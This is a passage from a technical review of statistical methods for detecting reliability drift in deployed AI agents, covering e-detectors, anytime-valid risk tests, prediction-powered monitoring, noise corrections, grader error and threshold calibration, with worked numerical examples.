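Shin and colleagues solve it by sending in a new gambler with $1 at every session and adding up everybody's money. If $L_n$ is the multiplier for session $n$, here 1.2 or 0.978, the total is

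$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1}+1), \qquad M_0 = 0,$$

and the alarm comes when $M_n$ reaches $1/\alpha$. They call such a total an e-detector. Its guarantee has a short proof. The gamblers have brought in $1 per session and the games are at best fair, so their expected total at the alarm is no more than the expected number of sessions until then. But the total at the alarm is at least $1/\alpha$, so the average run length must be at least $1/\alpha$ too.

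For the example agent, a threshold of 70,000 guarantees an average of at least 350 days between false alarms. By a continuous approximation, the actual average is about 370 days, and the chart detects the rise to 12% in 10 to 11 days. That is only about a day slower than the cumulative sum with the threshold calculated from the Markov chain. Page's rule, which tracks only the richest gambler, takes 24 days with the same guaranteed threshold. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend using the sum of all the gamblers' wealth when the operator can't calculate an exact threshold, for example because healthy sessions vary in difficulty.

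An e-detector can also bound the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The operator gives later gamblers less starting money, so that their combined starting money never exceeds $1. The detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, as Shin and colleagues point out. If one gambler starts each day, with $1/(d(d+1)) on day $d$, and the alarm is raised when the gamblers' combined money reaches $20, the rise to 12% takes roughly 18 days to detect if it happens on day 30, and about a month if it happens after a year.

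### Has reliability changed, or has it crossed the limit?

If an agent's failure rate rises from 5% to 7%, it has changed, but an operator who has promised customers a rate of at most 10% may not need to act. An agent that steadily fails 14% of its sessions breaks that promise even though it is in statistical control.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should mean harm. Their test ignores any change that leaves the failure rate within a tolerance ε of the baseline. It computes an upper confidence bound $U_0$ on the baseline rate and a lower confidence sequence $L_t$ for the rate since deployment, and raises an alarm when

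$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon.$$

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two error levels. The operator can also replace the right-hand side with a fixed limit, such as the promised 10%.

Using $U_0$ accounts for the uncertain baseline but makes detection much slower. For the example agent with a ten-day baseline, the 95% upper bound is 11.1%. Even with no added tolerance and a change present from the first day, a gambler with ideal bets needs about 37 days to show that a 12% failure rate exceeds 11.1%, compared with about a week to show that it exceeds 10%.

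If the rate can vary over time, the test applies to its average since monitoring began, which Podkopaev and Ramdas call the running risk. This average responds slowly after a long healthy period, as does a baseline that the operator updates every day.

A simulation in GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* shows how serious this delay can be. An assistant has 100 conversations a week for 50 weeks, humans label 20 of them each week, and the limit is a 30% hallucination rate. On a stream with a constant rate of 28%, separate weekly intervals gave four false alarms and the running-risk monitor gave none. On a second stream, the rate began to climb after week 15 and passed 30% in week 18, but the monitor did not raise an alarm until week 38, when the true rate was about 55%. The monitor's confidence level was only 70%, and a stricter setting would have taken longer.

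GLIDE suggests restricting the average to recent batches. This restores sensitivity, but each new window is in effect a new test, so the original bound no longer covers all the windows unless the operator divides the allowed error probability among them. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) offers another method, which detects when a model's expected loss rises. Its expected detection delay is shorter for larger rises.

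An e-detector can also signal a breach of the limit if the gamblers bet against the limit instead of the baseline. Shin and colleagues illustrated this with the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They defined the normal state as an average points difference of −1 or worse, and chose a threshold that guarantees at least 1,000 games between false alarms on average. The e-detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. This method is better than a running average for an operator who wants to know whether the agent is breaking the limit now.

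| Method | Question it answers | Promise about false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Control chart or cumulative sum | Has the rate changed from the baseline? | Average interval, if the model of healthy sessions is right |
| E-detector against the baseline | Has the rate risen above the baseline? | Average interval of at least $1/\alpha$ |
| E-detector against the limit | Has the recent rate risen above the limit? | Average interval of at least $1/\alpha$ |
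| Running-risk test | Has the average since launch crossed the limit? | Bounded chance of ever raising one |

### Few human labels and many automatic scores

All these methods need grades that the operator trusts, and human grades are expensive. Suppose people can label only 20 of the example agent's 200 daily sessions. A cumulative sum on those labels, set to give a false alarm every 350 days, takes about 47 days to detect the rise to 12%, nearly five times as long as when all 200 are labeled.

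Prediction-powered monitoring adds automatic scores and uses the human labels to correct them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate each period's failure rate from $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled sessions as

$$\hat R = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i + \eta\left[\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde y_j - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde y_i\right],$$

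where $y$ is a human grade, $\tilde y$ is an automatic one and η sets how much weight the automatic grades get. Suppose people find that 12% of the labelled sessions failed, while the automatic grader puts the figure at 16% for those sessions and 14% for the rest. The labelled sample was apparently a little harder than average, so with η = 1 the estimate is 12 + (14 − 16) = 10%. If the automatic grader is always four points too harsh, the error cancels inside the bracket.

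The correction is unbiased however bad the automatic grader is, as long as people label a random sample of sessions from every period and the operator sets η using only data from earlier periods. If people label mostly sessions that customers complained about, the estimate will be biased.

With the best η, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right),$$

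where ρ is the correlation between human and automatic grades. At a correlation of 0.7, the 20 labels are worth about 36, and the delay falls from 47 days to about 33. More automatic scores would barely help, because at this correlation they can never make a label worth more than two. At 0.9, the ceiling is about five.

Zhang and colleagues combine this estimate with the running-risk test. In one experiment, a small language model answered benchmark questions, with one true label and 15 unlabelled questions at each step. The questions became harder from step 200, and the running risk passed its limit at step 280. The monitor that used only true labels raised its alarm at about step 530, and the prediction-powered monitor at about step 500. With a stronger labelling model and an adaptive η, the prediction-powered monitor's average alarm step fell to 450. Zhang and colleagues allowed a total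 false-alarm risk of 25%, so an operator who wants 5% should expect longer delays from both monitors.

Automatic scores can even delay the alarm. The corrected estimate can fall below 0 or above 1, so the test must rescale it, which shrinks the signal to a third of its size when η = 1. Zhang and colleagues show that their monitor is faster only if the reduction in variance outweighs this loss of signal.

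Li uses a similar estimate with an expensive language-model grader instead of people. Scoring every item with a cheap grader and 30% with the expensive one cost 43% as much as using the expensive one for every item, but this version missed 28% of the simulated losses. Li's detector also had to run separately for each topic, because a pooled version missed mild losses that affected only one topic at every sampling rate tried.

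Podkopaev and Ramdas note that their test also works when labels arrive in delayed batches, but if every label is ten days late, the alarm will be ten days late too. Delays are more dangerous when failures and successes are labeled at different speeds. A customer who didn't get a refund may complain the same day, while the operator may count a session as successful only after 30 days without a complaint. Counting each label as it arrives would make every recent week look worse than it was, so the operator should wait until all of a day's sessions have labels. Automatic scores can't safely replace the missing labels, because the correction applied to them would rely on old labels and miss any recent change in the grader.

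### Which guarantee is worth the price?

Supporters of control charts can point out that an agent in production will probably get worse eventually. If the operator investigates each alarm and then resumes monitoring, false alarms create recurring work, and their average frequency is the right measure to plan around. The chart's average detection delay also stays bounded however long the agent has been reliable, whereas a test with a fixed lifetime risk of false alarm has to require stronger evidence over time.

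The case for anytime-valid tests is strongest when a single false alarm has serious consequences, such as suspending the agent or triggering a contractual penalty. The operator can also defend the result without simulating healthy traffic. In a discussion piece without experiments, Xie considers anytime-valid reasoning a natural fit for language models because people often query them repeatedly and use the outputs selectively, which makes it hard to fix a sample size in advance.

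Li's experiment is the most direct comparison, and betting did better in it. On the first dataset, the e-process raised false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams and detected a subtle change of grader in 97% of runs. A Page-Hinkley test with a calibrated threshold had a similar false-alarm rate, 8%, but detected the change in only 8% of runs. On the second dataset, the e-process detected the change in 83% of runs and Page-Hinkley in 40%. This doesn't show that betting is better in general, because Page-Hinkley depends heavily on the size of change it is set up to detect, and Li calibrated it on only 60 streams. The change also came after just 60 healthy scores, so the experiment hardly tested how much a long healthy history slows an e-process.

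For routine monitoring of the example agent, a cumulative sum or an e-detector that averages 350 days between false alarms is the better choice, because it detects a two-point loss in about ten days and a false alarm leads to only one investigation. An operator who has promised customers a maximum failure rate could add an anytime-valid test against that limit and suspend the agent only if that test raises an alarm.

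## Noise beyond simple sampling error, and how to normalise for it

Most of the false-alarm figures so far assume that a healthy agent's sessions fail independently, that each has the same chance of failing, and that the grader never changes. All three assumptions can fail in deployment. Some violations make the measured failure rate vary more than the formulas allow, which produces extra false alarms. Others shift the measured rate even though the agent hasn't changed.

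### Repeating the same tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the largest study of run-to-run variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three models in two harnesses at two sampling settings on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems with automated tests. They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 sessions. The success rates of identical runs had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be only noise.

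The warning is sound, but this noise is no larger than ordinary sampling error. An agent that solves 34.4% of 500 independent tasks has a standard error of 2.1 points, and the ten runs of one such agent had a standard deviation of only 1.5. The runs agree better than the formula predicts because they all use the same tasks. If task $i$ has its own success probability $p_i$, and $p$ is the average, the variance of a single result splits into two parts:

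$$p(1-p) = \operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \overline{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

The first part comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, which stay the same when the run is repeated, so only the second part varies from run to run. For this agent, the second part is about half of the total, though ten runs give only a rough estimate.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the same split with up to 64 attempts per question. It reports the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, this share ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. In GPT-4o's case, the other 70% of the variance came from the agent succeeding on some attempts at a question and failing on others.

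Borderline tasks produce much of this inconsistency. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Most of the variation in the overall score came from whether the agent completed the task, and much less came from the language model that judged its work. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran an agent three times on operations research problems. The agent solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once, but only one all three times.

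An operator who reruns a fixed set of tasks should take the control limits from repeated runs of a healthy agent, because the binomial formula would set them too wide. Fixed tasks also reduce the number of sessions needed to compare two agents. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference with 80% probability takes nine runs, or 4,500 sessions, per agent. With a new task for every session and a success rate of 34%, it would take about 8,800 sessions per agent.

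Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next token, doesn't remove the noise. Rounding and batching on the servers still produce small differences that grow. In one example, two runs wrote the same 93 tokens before their wording diverged. One then searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory, and only the second fixed the bug. For one model, zero temperature also cut the success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

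Such variation is easy to mistake for drift unless one calculates the expected noise. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs about 105 tests on many models every day. The models often swapped ranks over two weeks in August 2026, and the paper suggests that models "may both progress and degrade post-deployment", but it doesn't test this against chance. A model that passes two-thirds of 105 tests has a binomial standard error of 4.6 percentage points, or about 3 if half of the variance comes from fixed differences between tests. Closely matched models would therefore swap ranks often even if neither changed. The two models with the largest fluctuations had also taken only 4 of the 11 groups of tests, so sampling noise should affect them most.

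### Memory limits and broken servers

An agent can also fail because the machine it runs on fails. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running the same model, harness and tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six memory and processor allowances. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strictest allowance to 0.5% with no limit, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

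Most of the fall in errors came before the rise in success. Tripling the strict allowance cut errors to 2.1%, but success changed no more than noise would explain, because most of the sessions that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the extra memory let the agent use previously impossible methods, such as installing large software libraries. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added just 1.54 points. The effect therefore depends heavily on the tasks, and a memory limit may hardly affect a customer-service agent that mostly looks up orders.

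Time limits affect scores in the same way. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing both time and memory limits on the same benchmark raised scores by 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a handful of tasks that had kept timing out.

*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) discarded trials that the infrastructure had ruined, roughly 27% of the total, from its analysis of Terminal-Bench. Doing the same with a deployed agent's sessions is risky because it can make a fault look like a large improvement. Suppose that the customer-service agent, which normally fails 20 of 200 graded sessions a day, begins to hit a memory limit in 12 of them, and that 8 of those 12 would have failed anyway. If the operator counts all 12 as failures, the failure rate rises from 10% to 12%. If the operator discards them, 12 failures remain among 188 sessions and the rate falls to 6.4%.

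Customers receive no refund in either case, so the main chart should include these sessions. A separate chart of infrastructure errors would show where the extra failures come from.

### Several sessions from one customer

Sessions from the same customer tend to succeed or fail together, for instance because the customer has an unusual account that the agent can't handle. Suppose each customer has $m$ sessions, and the results of any two of them have correlation $\rho$. If a single result has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the customer's total is

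$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. With five sessions per customer and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1.4. The example agent's 200 sessions then carry as much information as 143 independent ones, and the standard deviation of the daily rate rises by 18%, from 2.12 to 2.51 points.

That increase makes false alarms about four times as frequent, because the three-sigma limit is now 2.5 true standard deviations above the centre line. In a model of 40 customers with five sessions each, the p-chart that alarms at 33 failures gives a false alarm about once every 93 days, compared with once every 343 days before. Raising the threshold to 36 failures brings the interval between false alarms back to about a year, but detecting a rise in the failure rate to 12% then takes about 44 days on average, up from 27.

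Avoiding the correlation is better than correcting for it. If the agent has enough customers, the operator can grade one session from each of 200 customers instead of five from each of 40, which brings the design effect back to 1 without grading more sessions. Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion about tests. In their example, dividing 400 attempts evenly among 100 questions instead of 10 lowers the standard error by 68%.

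In their study, 64 attempts per question and an intraclass correlation of 0.5 give a design effect of 32.5, so 3,200 attempts at 50 questions predict performance on new questions about as well as 98 independent attempts would. One of their standard-error formulas treats every attempt as independent, which would make the result look nearly six times as precise as it is.

### Overdispersed failure rates

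An agent's true failure rate moves a little every day, for example because a promotion brings in impatient customers or a supplier's database is slow. Observed daily failure rates therefore vary more than they would if sessions were independent and had a constant failure rate, which is called overdispersion. The operator often can't identify the source of the extra variation.

Day-to-day variation in the true rate matters most when samples are large. If that variation has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the measured rate on 200 sessions has a standard deviation of 2.35 points, close to the 2.12 that the binomial formula gives. With 5,000 sessions, the formula gives 0.42 points, but the actual standard deviation is 1.09. A p-chart would then raise a false alarm on about one day in eight.

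David Laney's p′-chart widens the limits by an amount estimated from the data. As *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* sets it out, the operator first expresses each day's rate as a number of binomial standard deviations from the mean:

$$z_i = \frac{p_i-\bar p}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the p-chart's standard deviation for that day's number of sessions. The next step is to average the absolute differences between consecutive values of $z_i$. If the binomial formula were right, that average would be about 1.128. Dividing by 1.128 therefore gives the factor $\sigma_z$ by which the real variation exceeds the expected variation, and the limits become

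$$\bar p \pm 3\,\sigma_i\,\sigma_z.$$

For the example agent, consecutive daily counts should differ by 4.8 failures on average. If they differ by 5.7 in the baseline period, $\sigma_z$ is 1.19 and the upper limit rises from 16.4% to 17.6%.

*Closing the Fluid Gap*, a hospital improvement project, tested whether the observed variation exceeded the binomial prediction, and switched to Laney's chart only because it did. With a short baseline, that test will often miss overdispersion that matters. Over 28 days, the observed variance must be about 49% above the expected variance to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would detect a true excess of 40% less than half the time. An agent's operator can reasonably widen the limits by the estimated factor routinely, provided they have first checked the baseline for outages and other one-off events.

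Laney's method also assumes a particular relationship between the extra variation and sample size. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (2024) notes that the version for counts multiplies the variance by a constant. If the extra variation comes from a true rate that changes from day to day, limits for small samples need less widening than limits for large ones. With a factor of 1.2, Laney's limit for a 50-session Sunday is 25.3%, whereas adding the same day-to-day variance to every day gives 23.4%. Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed propose another chart for samples of varying size in *The I′-chart* (2026), which they call a preliminary investigation.

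In *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, the variance between 41 hospitals was 4.4 times what sampling error alone would produce. Several hospitals looked like outliers before the correction for this overdispersion, but only two did afterwards, one worse than expected and one better. Hospitals probably differ from each other more than an agent's days do, so these data don't show how large a correction an agent needs. The GPT-4o scores that Tschisgale and Wulff collected varied about as much as independent answers would, but they all came from a single question, whereas an agent's customers keep asking new ones.

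### Days that resemble the day before

When daily results are overdispersed, those from neighbouring days may also be correlated. If a slow database takes three days to repair, a bad Tuesday makes a bad Wednesday more likely. Laney's factor is calculated from the differences between neighbouring days, which are smaller when the days are correlated, so it misses part of the extra variation.

A residual chart handles it by predicting each day from the previous one and plotting the error of the prediction. The simplest model is

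$$x_t - \mu = \varphi\,(x_{t-1}-\mu) + e_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the day's failure count, $\mu$ its normal mean, $\varphi$ the correlation between neighbouring days and $e_t$ the unpredictable part. Suppose $\varphi$ is 0.3 and the agent had 28 failures on Monday, eight more than usual. The prediction for Tuesday is 22.4. If Tuesday brings 26, the residual is 3.6, and that goes on the chart. If the model is right, the residuals are independent and the usual limits apply to them.

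Using residuals weakens the signal of a lasting change. If the failure rate rises from 10% to 12% and stays there, the first day's residual is four failures higher on average. From the second day, the model's forecast already includes part of the rise, so the residual averages only 2.8 failures higher. By the usual approximation, a cumulative sum on the residuals needs nearly twice as much data to detect the rise as it would if the days were independent.

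This loss is not a defect of the residual chart, since correlated days simply contain less information. The variance of a long average of such days is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi} = \frac{1.3}{0.7} \approx 1.86,$$

so an operator who prefers a sliding window has to widen its limit by about 36%. An estimate of $\varphi$ from 28 days has a standard error of about 0.19, which makes it hard to tell 0.3 from zero. Several months of baseline data are needed before a residual chart is worth the trouble.

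If the pattern depends on the time of day, a simpler remedy is to grade sessions from all hours in fixed proportions. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates fluctuate this way, probably because response times do, but calls the evidence anecdotal. An operator can use fixed proportions without knowing whether the effect is real.

### A change in the mix of tasks

So far the corrections have dealt with extra noise. A change in what customers ask for moves the average itself. Suppose the agent fails 5% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones. When hard tasks make up a quarter of the traffic, its failure rate is

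$$0.75 \times 5\% + 0.25 \times 25\% = 10\%.$$

If hard tasks rise to 35% of the traffic, the failure rate becomes 0.65 × 5% + 0.35 × 25% = 12%. The agent handles both kinds of task as well as before, yet the cumulative sum designed to detect this loss raises an alarm after 9.5 days on average.

Stratification means charting each kind of task separately. A change in the mix of tasks then doesn't shift the failure rate on either chart, but each chart has fewer sessions. On the original mix, separate p-charts for 150 easy and 50 hard sessions a day would together give a false alarm every 161 days on average. If the odds of failure rose by a quarter on both kinds of task, taking the overall rate to 12%, at least one chart would signal after about 23 days. A single p-chart of all 200 sessions, with its alarm set at 32 failures a day, would give fewer false alarms, one every 187 days, and would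 signal the same rise sooner, after about 18 days.

Reweighting keeps a single chart. The operator calculates the failure rate on each kind of task and combines the two in the baseline proportions. Suppose that on one day after the shift the agent fails 7 of 130 easy tasks and 17 of 70 hard ones. The raw rate is 12%, and the reweighted rate is

$$0.75 \times \frac{7}{130} + 0.25 \times \frac{17}{70} \approx 10.1\%.$$

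Reweighting also removes the noise from random daily changes in the task mix, which lowers the standard deviation slightly, from 2.12 to 2.03 points. It works badly when one kind of task becomes rare. If only 10 of the 200 sessions are hard, each has to count as five, and the standard deviation rises to 3.6 points.

A risk-adjusted cumulative sum, which the statistician Stefan Steiner and colleagues developed for monitoring surgeons, avoids this by adjusting each session's score. Let $p_t$ be the chance that the healthy agent would fail session $t$, and let $R$ be the increase in the odds of failure that the operator wants to detect. The score is

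$$\ln\frac{R}{1-p_t+Rp_t} \text{ for a failure}, \qquad \ln\frac{1}{1-p_t+Rp_t} \text{ for a success}.$$

As in Page's procedure, the running total never falls below zero. With $R = 1.25$, which corresponds to the rise from 10% to 12% on the original mix, the scores are:

| Task | Normal failure rate | Score for a failure | Score for a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | +0.211 | −0.012 |
| Hard | 25% | +0.163 | −0.061 |

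A failure counts for more on an easy task, and a success counts for more on a hard one. While the agent is healthy, the average score is negative for both kinds of task, so a change in the mix of tasks can't make the total climb steadily. After a real drop in reliability, each session adds about 8% more evidence on average than it would with unadjusted scores. This is the best of these methods for detecting small drops across all tasks, but the operator should also keep the stratified rates to see which kind of task an alarm comes from.

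A regression model that predicts each session's risk can adjust for many features at once. *A time-adjusted control chart for monitoring surgical outcome variations* adjusts for age, diagnosis, type of operation and other illnesses, and allows for the correlation between patients at the same hospital. For partial-credit grades, such as the share of a checklist that the agent completed, *Beta regression control chart for monitoring fractions and proportions* (2018) derives control limits that depend on such features.

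A careless adjustment can remove the drift itself. The surgical chart also adjusts for the calendar year, which makes sense for comparing one hospital with a general trend. An agent has no such peer group, so a model that includes the date would treat a slow decline as normal. Adjusting for conversation length causes the same problem. If a worse agent needs more turns, the model will classify its sessions as hard and adjust away the extra failures. It is safer to use only features fixed before the agent began to act, such as the customer's first message and account type.

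No adjustment can account for a kind of task that was absent from the baseline, so the shop's first customs questions need their own chart until there are enough of them to set a baseline. The raw rate remains the right measure of what customers experience, because a customer whose request fails doesn't care whether it was a hard one.

### Errors by the grader

Most graders make mistakes. Let the sensitivity $Se$ be the chance that the grader marks a real failure as a failure, and the specificity $Sp$ the chance that it marks a real success as a success. If the agent's true failure rate is $p$, the grader reports real failures that it caught plus successes that it marked wrongly:

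$$q = Se\,p + (1-Sp)(1-p).$$

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, an agent that fails 10% of its sessions has an observed rate of 0.09 + 0.018 = 10.8%.

Now suppose the provider updates the model behind the grader, and the grader's specificity falls from 98% to 95.8%. The observed failure rate rises to 12.8%. On a chart this looks the same as the two-point loss, although the agent is unchanged. Sensitivity would have to change by 20 points to move the rate as far. Specificity has nine times the effect because nine sessions in ten are successes, any of which the grader can wrongly mark as a failure. The chart depends more on the grader's specificity as the agent becomes more reliable.

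A fall in the grader's sensitivity can instead hide a real loss of reliability. If the agent's true failure rate rises to 12% while the grader's sensitivity falls from 90% to 75%, the observed rate stays at 10.8%. This could happen if the same model runs both the agent and the grader, and an update makes both worse. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title as the name for failures during which every available measurement looks normal.

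Solving the equation for $p$ gives a corrected rate, which *A New p-Control Chart with Measurement Error Correction* builds into an EWMA:

$$p = \frac{q-(1-Sp)}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

The corrected daily rate has a standard deviation of 2.49 points instead of 2.12, so the grader's errors lose as much information as leaving 55 of the 200 sessions ungraded. The correction can't recover that information, because it multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor. It also assumes that the grader's error rates are known and constant. If the specificity has fallen and the operator still uses the old figure, the corrected rate rises from 10% to 12.25%, so the correction slightly exaggerates the false drift.

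It is mainly useful for putting results from two graders on the same scale when people have measured the error rates of both. To notice a slip, the operator needs to test the grader separately. If people have confirmed about 330 successful sessions, regrading them has an 80% chance of revealing the slip from 98% to 95.8% in a single test at the 5% level. The agent can't affect the result because its work in those sessions is finished. Regrading them is also a useful check after an alarm.

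### Standardised scores

Operators often want to combine grades that have different scales, such as an empathy score out of 5 and a checklist score out of 100. The usual way is to subtract the baseline mean and divide by the baseline spread:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu_0}{s_0}.$$

A standardised value of 2 means two baseline standard deviations above the baseline mean on either scale. Standardising is harmless as long as $\mu_0$ and $s_0$ come from a healthy baseline period and stay fixed.

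An unusual event in the baseline can hide a real change. Suppose one of the 28 baseline days was an outage with 60 failures. The mean rises from 20 failures to 21.4, and the standard deviation roughly doubles, from 4.2 to about 8.6. A three-sigma alarm would then need 48 failures instead of 33. An agent that failed 20% of its sessions, twice the normal rate, would trigger it on only about one day in eleven. The operator can remove the outage day after confirming its cause, or use a measure of spread that a single extreme day barely affects, such as one based on the median.

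Recalculating the mean and spread every week hides drift in the average score, because each week's standardised scores then average zero whatever the agent does. Standardising each human reviewer's scores separately can hide drift in a less obvious way. It corrects for differences in strictness, which an interviewing firm has measured among its own reviewers. But a reviewer who joins after the agent has declined has seen only the worse sessions, and their standardised scores will also average zero. Reviewers should first grade a common set of old sessions, so that analysts can separate differences in strictness from differences between periods.

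### Calibrating the alarm on matched null data

An operator who can't model all these effects can estimate the alarm limit from a null stream (data that contain no change). The null stream has to match how the monitor will run in production, including its sample sizes. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) shows in a simulation how bad the results of a mismatch can be.

One monitor looks for changes in how an agent reasons. It converts the written reasoning from each session into a list of 128 numbers, averages 500 validated sessions to form a baseline, and measures the distance between that baseline and the average of the latest 100 sessions. One way to set a threshold for the highest-risk agents is to split the 500 baseline sessions into random halves many times, measure the distance between the averages of the two halves each time, and take the distance that 5% of the splits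 exceed. With that threshold, the monitor raised a false alarm for about 90% of the unchanged agents.

The sample sizes explain why. The noise in the squared difference between two averages is proportional to the sum of one over each sample size:

$$\frac{1}{250}+\frac{1}{250} = 0.008 \quad\text{for the halves}, \qquad \frac{1}{500}+\frac{1}{100} = 0.012 \quad\text{in production}.$$

A healthy agent's distance in production is therefore about 1.5 times as large as in the split data. Because the distance combines 128 numbers, it varies little around its average. This puts the 5% threshold only about 20% above the average for the split data, so nearly every healthy window in production exceeds it.

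Narayanan and Nagaraj fix this by drawing two random samples with replacement from the baseline, one of 500 sessions and one of 100, and recording the distance between their averages. They repeat this 1,000 times and set the threshold from the results. In the simulation, all ten unchanged agents then stayed at 0.6 to 0.9 times their thresholds, while the seven with artificial drift reached 3.3 to 8.3 times theirs.

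The mismatch can also make a threshold too loose. The lowest-risk agents had only 50 baseline sessions, so each half of the baseline had 25 and was noisier than the production comparison. The resulting threshold was 0.126, compared with about 0.052 from the matched method, and one agent with real drift received only a mild warning.

The sample-size arithmetic is convincing by itself, but the clean separation is weaker evidence because the simulation used artificial vectors, a single random seed and a large change. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that their method assumes independent sessions and could set the threshold too low if real sessions are correlated over time.

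The error is smaller for a plain failure rate, but still serious. Suppose the operator splits a 28-day baseline into two fortnights, works out the difference between them that would be exceeded by chance 5% of the time, and uses it as the limit for comparing the latest week with all 28 days. The false-alarm rate is then about 7% per check, or about 27% if the operator compares a single day with the 28 days.

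An operator who sets a control limit by resampling the baseline can preserve its correlations as well as match the sample sizes. Drawing whole customers instead of single sessions keeps the correlation within customers, and drawing whole weeks keeps the weekly cycle and the correlation between days. A limit set from these resamples includes the design effect and overdispersion without a formula for either. Drawing whole weeks requires a long baseline, because four weeks of grades provide only four weeks to draw from. The limit also can't account for anything absent from the baseline, such as a new kind of customer or an update to the grader.

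## Experiments with a known change

A null stream, which contains no change, is enough to measure how often a monitor raises false alarms. To measure detection delay, an experimenter has to change something at a known moment and repeat the run many times. Few people have done this with language models in long conversations, and in the most thorough attempt the monitors mostly failed.

### A hundred turns with a correct answer

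Şenol's second study used 100-turn conversations about a changing state, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. One turn might report that a warehouse has received 40 crates of a part, and the next might ask how many crates it now holds. A solver program tracked the true state, so every answer could be graded exactly.

Şenol first tested each model on single questions to find out what counted as easy, medium and hard for it. In two of the five scenarios, the questions stayed easy or hard throughout, and these conversations served as null streams. In the other three, the difficulty rose in steps at turns 34 and 68, jumped at turn 51, or rose at turn 34 and fell back at turn 67. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each had 30 conversations, six per scenario, in two versions. In one version, the model saw the whole transcript, including its own earlier answers. In the other,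 it saw only the current turn and a correct summary of the state, which the solver supplied.

With the full transcript, the models got about 60% of the answers right in the first five turns, but only about 10% after turn 20. Accuracy fell in every scenario, at nearly the same pace for all three models. Even when the questions stayed easy, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 10% to 14%, compared with 82% to 86% for models given the summary. The cause is less clear, because the summary shortened the prompt, removed the model's earlier answers and corrected its errors all at once. In Şenol's first study, on short maths problems, keeping the earlier answers cut GPT-4o-mini's final success rate from 90% to 69%, so they probably cause some of the decline.

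An operator seldom has a solver, so Şenol also recorded three measures that need no correct answer. Coherence is the absence of contradictions between consecutive steps of the model's reasoning. Consistency is how often several answers to the same prompt agree, and stability is how similar their reasoning is. For GPT-4o-mini, the only model with complete data on all three, they changed as follows:

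| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

A model with the wrong stock figure can reason from it without contradiction and reach the same wrong answer every time. Consistency rose over turns 6 to 15, while accuracy halved, and fell only later.

### Monitors that missed the change

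Şenol applied five detectors to 20-turn averages of these measures: a cumulative sum, Page-Hinkley, an EWMA, ADWIN and the drift detection method (DDM). DDM compares the running error rate with its lowest value so far. For each detector, he looked for the most sensitive threshold that gave an alarm in at most 5% of the stationary conversations. An alarm counted as a detection if it came within 33 turns of the change.

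This procedure failed with the full transcript because accuracy also collapsed in the stationary conversations. In most configurations, no accuracy threshold could keep false alarms to 5%, and monitors of the other measures detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes. Accuracy began to decline at the first turn, so there was no healthy period to use as a baseline.

The version with the summary was a fairer test, since only the scheduled changes remained. Şenol developed the alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama and Gemma. The cumulative sum on accuracy caught 6 of 18 changes for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. For Llama, a rule based on coherence gave alarms in 11 of the 18 conversations with a change and 6 of the 12 stationary ones, which is hardly better than guessing. For Gemma, it gave alarms in 16 of 18 and 3 of 12, so there may be some signal, though at five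 times the permitted rate of false alarms. Correcting the ADWIN coding error described earlier did not change these findings.

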